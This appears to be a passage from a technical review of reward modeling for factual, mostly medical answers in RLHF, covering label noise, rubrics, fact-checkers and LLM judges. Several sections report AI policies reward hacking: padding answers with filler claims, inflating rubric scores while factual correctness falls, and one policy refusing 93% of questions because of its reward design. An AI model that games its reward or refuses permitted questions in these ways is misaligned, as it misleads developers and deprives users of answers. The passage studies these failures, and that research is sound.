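Combining the five reward models' scores works because the models respond differently to the same random mistakes. If most physicians on a project overrated assertive answers, all five models would learn to overrate them too. Their scores would then agree, so no way of combining them would lower the reward for those answers.

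Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to make a single reward model more robust. Their network describes an answer with a list of features θ and multiplies them by a list of weights Φ that all answers share:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

The network's features and weights are uncertain quantities that cannot be negative. Training pushes most of them toward zero, which should make the model rely less on accidental cues such as length. The team trained this model and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on 40,000 comparisons, with and without randomly flipping 25% of the labels. The table gives accuracy before and after flipping.

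| Base model and test | Ordinary reward model | Bayesian reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | 68.8% to 66.0% | 74.2% to 71.8% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 64.5% to 61.1% | 72.5% to 67.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, held-out pairs | 74.5% to 71.2% | 77.2% to 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench | 75.7% to 67.5% | 79.7% to 80.6% |

The Bayesian model was more accurate in every row, but in the first three it already had most of its lead before the flips. It clearly withstood the flips better only in the last row.

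These figures measure the accuracy of reward models, not of policies. Duan and colleagues ran PPO with a reward model trained without added flips, so their results don't show how flipped labels affect policies. The reported gains from PPO also need correcting. According to the paper, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for one policy and from 55.7% to 62.3% for another. But the starting scores it lists for those benchmarks average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the gains are only 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test, on which accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. A jump this large more likely reflects a change in how the policy formats its answers than newly learned facts.

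### Asking narrower questions

Another way to get more reliable labels is to ask annotators something easier to answer. As described earlier, Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers check answers against source passages and mark specific faults. The same workers also compared whole answers in pairs, which took about as long. The reward model trained on whole-answer preferences predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time. The one trained on completeness judgments predicted 70.9% of pairs, and the one trained on factual errors classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. (About two thirds of sentences had no factual error, so always answering "no error" would already have scored fairly well.)

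The team then trained T5-large policies with PPO. In the fine-grained version, the policy received +0.5 after each sentence if the factuality model found no error and −0.5 if it found one. It also received +0.3 or −0.3 after each sub-sentence for relevance, repetition and coherence, and a completeness reward at the end. In the preference version, it received a single score for the whole answer.

| Policy | Sentences without factual errors | Sub-sentences relevant and coherent | Completeness score |
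|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.749 | 0.513 | −0.053 |
| PPO, preference reward | 0.781 | 0.482 | 0.101 |
| PPO, fine-grained rewards | 0.816 | 0.513 | 0.139 |

The three reward models that trained the fine-grained policy also produced these scores, so the comparison favors that policy. The human evaluation is better evidence. Crowdworkers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions and found the fewest factual errors in the fine-grained policy's answers. They judged its answers more complete than the preference policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained policy in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and the preference policy in 24.5% (49 answers). A gap at least this wide would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

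The preference policy also made far fewer factual errors than the starting model, although its reward model predicted workers' choices only slightly better than chance. Even a weak reward signal can evidently favor more factual answers on average. However, the policy's answers contained more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence than the starting model's.

The fine-grained policy's advantage may come partly from clearer labels and partly from rewards that arrived closer to the text they scored. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues used an existing toxicity detector to reward either the whole text or each sentence. Whole-text rewards lowered toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and sentence-level rewards lowered it to 0.081, so more precise timing helped even though the labels came from the same detector.

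Separate rewards also expose a conflict between accuracy and readability. The team changed the weight on the relevance reward and kept the others fixed.

| Weight on relevance and coherence | Sentences without factual errors | Sub-sentences relevant and coherent | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.760 | 0.637 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.816 | 0.513 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.860 | 0.425 | 110 |

For example, suppose the policy adds a true sentence of background from the passages, and the relevance model labels both of its sub-sentences irrelevant. The sentence gets a factuality reward of 0.5. At a relevance weight of 0.3, the two penalties total 0.6, so adding the sentence lowers the total reward by 0.1. At a weight of 0.2, the penalties total 0.4, so adding it raises the total reward by 0.1. Leaving aside any effect on completeness, the lower weight therefore rewards the policy for padding its answers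 with accurate but unnecessary material.

Removing a reward had stronger effects. Without the factuality reward, the share of sentences without factual errors fell to 0.640 on the development set, below the starting model's 0.735. The policy answered more directly, but it ignored the passages and often made things up. Without the relevance reward, answers became about 75% longer because the policy copied out large parts of the passages. Its factuality score also fell, from 0.825 to 0.771, so weakening the relevance reward doesn't always reduce errors.

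Almost none of the faults workers marked were about coherence, so the conflict is mainly between factuality and relevance. A developer who trains on overall preferences faces the same conflict, but the annotators' preferences determine the balance without anyone choosing the weights.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. Working with the same question-answering data, they saved reward models at different stages of training and used them to train three sizes of T5 with PPO. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. They attribute the result to overfitting when the reward model is too accurate. More reliable labels may therefore not produce better policies, even if they make reward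 models more accurate.

Chance is a simpler explanation. The team compared many combinations of reward model and training length, selected the best, and lists only one random seed. If they had tried twenty reward models and accuracy had no effect, the most accurate one would have come first only one time in twenty, and the winner would probably have come from the middle of the accuracy range.

The factuality range is also narrower than it appears. About a third of sentences contain an error, so the 64% model, which may have been trained for only two steps, may have reached that score by labeling every sentence error-free.

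Chen and colleagues scored the policies' answers with three other reward models, not human readers. These models' accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% match those of the reward models from the original project. The factuality judge was therefore hardly more accurate than the best of the reward models it was meant to assess, so a policy could score higher without making fewer errors. This doesn't explain the paradox, because a judge trained on the same data should share some mistakes with the most accurate reward models, which would have raised their policies' scores. The team also acknowledges that one dataset and one family of small models may not represent RLHF in general.

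Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephant in the Room* that more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained Alpaca-7B with PPO against four reward models of roughly equal size. People then compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in Anthropic's HH dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned HH pairs | Policy's answer better | Policy's answer worse |
|---|---|---|---|
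| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 2% |

The human evaluators were postgraduates, and GPT-4 ranked the policies in the same order as they did. Four reward models are too few to isolate the effect of accuracy, because they also differ in their training data. Ziya and Pythia were almost equally accurate, yet the policies trained with them differed widely in quality. But this study had people read the answers, and it used larger models than the paradox study did. The reward a policy earned during PPO was also a poor guide to its quality. The policy trained with Beaver earned the highest rewards and turned out worst, while the one trained with Starling earned the lowest and turned out best.

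Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of cleaner labels directly. GPT-4 judged each HH comparison four times, and the team dropped toxic, empty, duplicate and undecidable items. In 29% of the training comparisons they kept, GPT-4 preferred the answer that the human had rejected. They then trained two policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The cleaned data raised the policies' average scores from −10.1 to −9.4 and from −9.3 to −9.0.

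It is unclear whether the cleaned labels were more correct or just closer to an AI's preferences. Yeh and colleagues' audit put blatant mistakes in HH at about 5% at most, far below 29%. A larger Starling model judged the DPO policies, and it may share GPT-4's preferences because the Starling models were trained on AI feedback.

### Comparing more reward models

Studies with more reward models disagree about how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that measures such as accuracy were the best predictors it tested, and its benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relationship in simulated experiments. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and how the team measured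 accuracy mattered a good deal.

The choice of test pairs may account for much of this. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports results for policies trained with GRPO against 17 reward models. These same reward models' accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while their accuracy on another, designed to test cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

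*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO results for four reward models built from the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models built from other base models, or trained on different prompts, could score well on the benchmark and still produce weaker policies in PPO. A highly rated medical reward model may therefore work less well than its score suggests when used to train a policy from a different model family.

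Larger reward models sometimes help in ways that a benchmark doesn't capture. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best results. With the smallest, the policy raised its scores mostly by writing longer answers. A reward model's benchmark accuracy was a useful guide, but its resistance to this kind of exploitation mattered more.

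A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Their accuracy on the HelpSteer3 preference data correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a measure that also checked the reasoning predicted quality much better. Accuracy could hardly have predicted quality well here, because most of the reward models scored between 73% and 76%. Still, the finding makes sense for factuality. If a reward model prefers the correct answer about antibiotics because it is longer, it will get the pair right, but PPO will then teach the policy to write at length.

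### What accuracy on held-out pairs leaves out

Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks a pair of answers correctly, but it doesn't measure the size of the model's mistakes. Suppose one reward model scores a false answer 0.05 above a true one, and another scores it 2 points above. Both mistakes count as one error. At a β of 0.1, the first multiplies the odds that the trained policy gives the false answer rather than the true one by 1.6, while the second multiplies them by nearly 500 million.

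PPO also keeps changing the answers that the reward model judges. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares several reward models, using a larger one as the true reward. Three of them were about equally good at picking the best of several answers from the starting policy, but two of the three quickly led to reward hacking during PPO.

A less obvious problem is that an accurate reward model may barely distinguish between the answers a policy actually gives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyze this through reward variance:

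reward variance = average of (score − policy's average score)²,

taken over the policy's answers to a prompt. Say a policy gives a true answer and a false one equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, for a variance of 0.25. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001. Both rank the answers perfectly. By the growth formula in the previous section, training initially pushes toward the true answer 50 times as hard with the first reward model. At a β of 0.1, the second could never raise the true answer's share above about 55%, however long training lasted. Multiplying its scores by 50 would solve this, but would also enlarge any errors it made on other answers.

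Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on the time is ten times higher. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score.

They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. For example, a reward model might give one excellent answer out of 1,000 a very high score and rank the other 999 in exactly the wrong order. It would rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy would quickly learn to give the excellent answer.

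The team tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked all answers correctly but gave them scores that differed only slightly.

| Reward model's training pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
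|---|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, while accuracy on the dataset's answers correlated with it at −0.51. The second correlation is negative partly because the team deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that improved the policy slowly. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

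Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the trained reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could then fall. In further tests with public reward models, the least accurate model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward. These experiments used RLOO or GRPO instead of PPO and involved no human judges.

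Reward variance doesn't explain the accuracy paradox, at least for factuality. Chen and colleagues report that the reward model used to train the best policy on that task gave less variable rewards than the most accurate reward model did.

The gap between the last two columns matters more for a project with expensive experts. The reward model trained entirely on the dataset's answers was right on 76.2% of similar pairs but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy itself, and Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and were prone to reward hacking. Even if physicians agreed perfectly about answers from other models, a reward model trained on their labels could have the same problem. Some of their time would be better used comparing answers from the policy the developer intends to train.

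## Whether rubrics and automatic fact-checking remove the problem

A policy may write a million answers during PPO, far too many for physicians to read, so developers increasingly replace the expert's overall verdict with smaller checks that a program can run on every answer. A fact-checking program searches for evidence for each statement, and a rubric grader marks each criterion as met or not met.

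Narrow questions should also reduce disagreement, because physicians who agree on every fact can still prefer different answers overall. In Wu's fine-grained feedback project, crowdworkers agreed more often on whether a sentence contained a factual error than on which answer they preferred.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2024), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues set out to train a policy without human labels because human fact-checking is slow. In one project they cite, professionals took about nine minutes to check one AI-written biography. An automatic checker works in four steps.

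1. **Split.** A language model lists the claims in the answer. Answer B about the cold contains two: that a short course of antibiotics clears a cold, and that it stops the cold from spreading.
2. **Retrieve.** A program searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about each claim.
3. **Judge.** A language model reads the passages and marks each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. **Combine.** A formula turns the verdicts into one score. The simplest score is precision, the share of claims with support.

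Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, marked the more factually precise answer in each pair as preferred, and trained the policy with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter policy's factual error rate was 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. The same type of checker produced both the training preferences and the test scores, so part of the gain could come from learning what the checker accepts.

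Precision alone is a poor reward for PPO or similar methods, because an answer consisting of one safe, true statement gets a perfect score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × relevance,

where T is the number of claims and F the number with support. Relevance is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first two terms work out as follows for three invented answers.

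| Answer | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) | Sum at λ = 0.01 | Sum at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, supported | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 5 claims, all supported | 0.83 | 1.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 40 claims, 30 supported | 0.73 | 3.43 | 0.77 | 1.08 |

The first term mainly rewards precision, but the extra 1 in the denominator lowers the score of very short answers. The second term rewards the number of supported claims, regardless of how many are unsupported. With λ at 0.1, the long answer with ten unsupported claims scores higher than the one with five true claims.

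Even without the second term, padding raises the reward. Adding a claim increases F / (T + 1) on average whenever the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current value of F / (T + 1), and general facts that are easy to look up nearly always count as supported. If the five-claim answer adds ten true but irrelevant statements about winter weather, its first term rises from 0.83 to 0.94. The team's main version set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so this increase would be slightly larger than the whole relevance term.

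Chen and colleagues saw such padding in early experiments. When they asked a policy who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the comparisons in the last column.

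| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o judged the answers from the policy with the highest precision to be the least useful. Adding the relevance check to the precision reward lowered precision by less than two points and made the answers slightly better than the starting model's. No person checked the claims, and the team gives cost as the reason.

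### Rebuilding five factuality methods

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the gains reported for this and four other methods hold up. FactAlign, one of the five, uses KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. Chen and colleagues used the Dr. GRPO variant.

| Method | Trained with | Published result | Result in the comparison |
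|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | Biography precision up 5.6 points | Up 2.6 points |
| FactAlign | KTO | F1 (precision and detail combined) up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | GRPO | Accuracy on attempted questions from 1.9% to 4.6% | From 2.0% to 5.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Dr. GRPO | Biography precision up 21.2 points | Up 1.1 points |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | PPO | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

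None of the five methods reproduced in full. FLAME's gain in factuality partly held, but its claim of no loss in helpfulness did not. The team then trained all five from the same starting model, and none gave a substantial gain on a shared set of tests. Two policies lost about 18 and 25 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

The apparent improvement in the KnowRL row is misleading because the accuracy figure leaves out refusals. The released model refused 93% of questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of 3p − 1, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. This incentive need not lead to constant refusal,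 since the model in Amatya's own run of the full recipe hardly ever refused during training.

FAITH had the opposite problem, with its average biography shrinking from 274 words to 3. This raised precision because a three-word answer has little room for error. The shrinkage happened before PPO started, when the model learned to imitate short reference answers.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards gave more credit for length, format or brevity than for factuality. They call supported but irrelevant statements "filler claims". When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one policy wrote that it had no information and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The response scored 0.93 on the precision term. With Chen's reward, biographies that contained more filler scored higher.

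It is less clear whether training increased the filler. In biographies, the policy trained on Chen's full reward averaged about 1.1 filler claims, compared with 1.4 for the starting model. On more general questions, the trained policy averaged 4.4 and the starting model 4.0. This run used about 11% of the published training steps and trained a small add-on instead of the whole network. It is therefore weak evidence that the published gain was illusory, and it can't show how much filler a full run would produce.

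The checker also introduces errors. It gives a true claim the same label as a false one if its search finds no support for the claim. When the team replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, measured precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, a larger change than almost any method produced.

Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand, using the search results. They agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim only 78% of the time, a kappa of 0.50. Splitting an answer into claims evidently doesn't end disagreement, even when annotators have written rules and the evidence. They can differ over whether a passage supports every part of a claim, or whether the claim is specific enough to check.

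Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. So it mostly erred by rejecting true claims, which underrates an answer and is the less harmful kind of error. But a policy trained against it would learn to avoid true statements that are hard to find online, such as a specialist's warning about a rare drug interaction.

### Rewarding an answer for meeting a rubric

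A rubric can include requirements that a claim checker does not test, such as a warning the patient needs. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) built rubrics for 5,166 mostly medical prompts without asking physicians to write them.

1. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt.
2. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removed faulty criteria and grouped those with the same meaning.
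3. The team kept a criterion only if all three models had proposed it. Each rubric got at most ten of these, plus two general ones for factual correctness and appropriateness.

During training, Qwen3-32B marked each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward was the average, less a penalty for excessive length. Suppose a rubric for the cold requires an answer to state that antibiotics won't help, give the length of a typical cold and say when to see a doctor. One answer covers the first two correctly but gives dangerous advice on the third. Another covers only the first, correctly. An ordinary met-or-not-met rubric scores the dangerous answer higher, at 2/3 against 1/3, while ConRub-Med gives both 1/3.

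Zhu and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt. Giving all eight the same reward gives GRPO no training signal, so when this happened, the team divided the answers into four pairs and had Qwen3-32B compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it chose the same answer both times, the winner got an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. Otherwise both got 0.

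HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.3 |
| Rubrics from a single model | 23.6 to 26.0 |
| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 |
| Consensus rubrics, three-way scoring | 36.4 |
| The same, with the rule for ties | 39.0 |

InfiMed-ORBIT, an earlier method, scored at most 37.3 with a similar policy, using 28,000 prompts. The consensus rubrics produced the largest improvement over single-model rubrics. The tie rule's contribution is doubtful, because it produced a preference in only 90 of roughly 15,500 groups of answers. In the same comparison, a score for following instructions rose from 44 to 75. The team trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could explain much of this.

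Two medical experts, who didn't know where the criteria came from, rated rubrics for 17 questions. They judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. They did not rate whether the rubrics omitted anything important. Requiring three models to agree can remove a valid point that only one of them generates, and it does little to prevent errors that all three share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

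A higher rubric score can also accompany worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical and science rubrics. With a strong automatic grader, the medical policy's HealthBench score kept rising to the end of training. Three frontier models judging by the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of medical prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the starting model's answers on 78%. On 7-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

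The judges were models, so physicians might rate the answers differently. But the rubrics are a plausible explanation for the result. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% to criteria that checked for errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than they can anticipate every false statement a policy might add.

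ConRub-Med's negative marks only partly address this. With twelve criteria, if an answer goes from correct to wrong on the general factuality criterion, its score falls by 2/12, and it can recover this by covering two missing points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, which makes individual criteria harder to exploit but can't penalize an error that no criterion covers.

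### A judge that scores like a panel of physicians

Instead of writing better rubrics, a developer can train the automatic grader to apply existing ones as physicians do. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, PrecepTron, on a small part of this collection (between 2 and 46 cases per task) and tested it on other cases.

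Without such training, even frontier models were unreliable judges. On one diagnostic task with a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, while GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 30% and 28%. PrecepTron agreed with the physicians on 61%, and the physicians agreed with each other on 67%. On three of five tasks, PrecepTron's agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians.

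Agreement is defined loosely here. On two tasks, the judge's score can differ from the physician's by up to one point on a scale from 0 to 5, and on the others by up to 10% of the maximum score. A judge that always gave 4 out of 5 would agree with every physician who gave 3, 4 or 5. On real emergency-department cases, PrecepTron's training raised agreement by this measure, but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60.

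Still, PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new grading by physicians. This shows that a fairly small model can substitute for a particular panel, but not that the panel was right. Buckley and colleagues say PrecepTron inherits its panel's preferences and biases.

The team also found some evidence that the scoring may be lenient. They gave GPT-5 no more than the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of difficult cases that typically run to over 1,000 words. By PrecepTron's scoring, GPT-5 solved 42% of the cases if the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% if it had to come first. A policy trained under the looser rule could increase its reward by listing common diagnoses.

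No one trained a policy against PrecepTron, either. A judge can agree well with experts on existing answers and do much worse on answers from a policy trained to satisfy it. In the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel of stronger models on 83% of medical criteria before training. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had newly given the policy credit, and by the end it rejected 65%.

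### Where the experts' disagreement returns

Automatic grading can make scores almost perfectly repeatable without reducing disagreement among experts. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each of 823 cases. Each rubric had to score its author's favorite clinical note above their least favorite. One automatic grader then used both rubrics to rank ten new notes per case, and it gave nearly the same scores when it repeated the grading.

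The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the version of the note-writing software. Ignoring ties, the two rubrics put 69% to 79% of pairs in the same order, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed on the better of two summaries. The disagreement had moved from which text was better to which criteria to use and how to weight them. With later versions of the software, many notes scored close to the maximum, so their scores differed little, which probably lowered the correlation. The project's lead researchers work for the company that makes the software.

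Voting on criteria doesn't avoid this. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote on each proposed criterion, which is kept if at least two approve it. A requirement that only the lung specialist recognizes would be dropped before grading began, and the agreement figures for the finished rubric would not show the specialist's dissent.

Experts who agree on every verdict can still rank answers differently if they weight the criteria differently. Suppose one answer explains why antibiotics won't help but omits when to see a doctor, and another does the opposite. A physician who weights the two criteria 3 to 2 scores the answers 0.6 and 0.4, while one who weights them 2 to 3 reverses the scores. At a β of 0.1, switching between these weights changes the ideal policy's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by a factor of about 55. ConRub-Med avoids this disagreement by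 weighting all criteria equally, which is itself a choice of weights.

Automatic graders also have trouble with borderline answers that leave a requirement implicit, as did the physicians that Zheng and colleagues compared. About 35% of the undeserved credit that Mahmoud's team analyzed went to answers that never stated what the criterion required, or left out a necessary reason or qualification. Requiring an explicit statement in the criterion would make grading more consistent, but physicians might disagree over whether the patient needs that statement.

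Finally, a developer needs experts to validate the automatic judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test measures whether the model's labels are at least as good as those of a randomly chosen annotator, for example by being closer to the majority. At least one model passed on nine of the paper's ten datasets. This standard is more useful than an arbitrary agreement threshold, but it uses the human labels as its reference, so a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes passes more easily.

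Adding more automatic judges has the same weakness. *RewardBench 2* kept a factuality label only when two language models independently gave the same verdict, and then used spot checks. This removes many errors, but both models can still make the same one.

An overall agreement rate can also hide low agreement on particular criteria. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts matched an automatic judge exactly on 80.1% of ratings on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating each criterion separately. *MedRealMM* (2026) found that chance-corrected agreement between GPT-5 and physicians was 0.77 on positive criteria and 0.92 on negative ones. Positive criteria carry most of the weight in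 the rubrics that Mahmoud's team studied.

### What carries over to PPO

FAITH is the only training method described here that used PPO. Tian's team and FLAME used DPO, FactAlign used KTO, and the others used GRPO or a variant. PrecepTron and Shah's rubrics served only to evaluate answers.

Loopholes in a reward should carry over between training algorithms, because they don't depend on which one is used. If ten filler claims raise the score by 0.1, the ideal KL-penalized policy will favor them, whichever algorithm the developer uses to approximate it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. Both PPO and GRPO can do that. Amatya also found little difference between methods that sample new answers during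 training and those that learn from a fixed set, though the training runs may have been too short to show one.

A policy may find loopholes at different speeds under GRPO and PPO. In ConRub-Med, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight answers score 0.80 and the grader wrongly gives the eighth 0.81, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if it had scored 0.90. One doubtful verdict on a minor criterion can therefore have as much influence as a large difference in quality. PPO as described earlier keeps the size of the difference, although many implementations rescale advantages over a whole batch.

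ConRub-Med's rule for ties has no direct counterpart in PPO. PPO compares each answer's reward with the value network's prediction, so eight answers with equal rewards can all become more likely, or all less likely. PPO still doesn't learn which of them is best.

PPO may also benefit more from claim-level checks. ConRub-Med's version of GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages the true and false sentences in that answer equally. In Wu's fine-grained feedback project, PPO received a separate factuality reward after each sentence. In Amatya's comparison, none of the claim-level methods that sampled new answers during training rewarded sentences individually.
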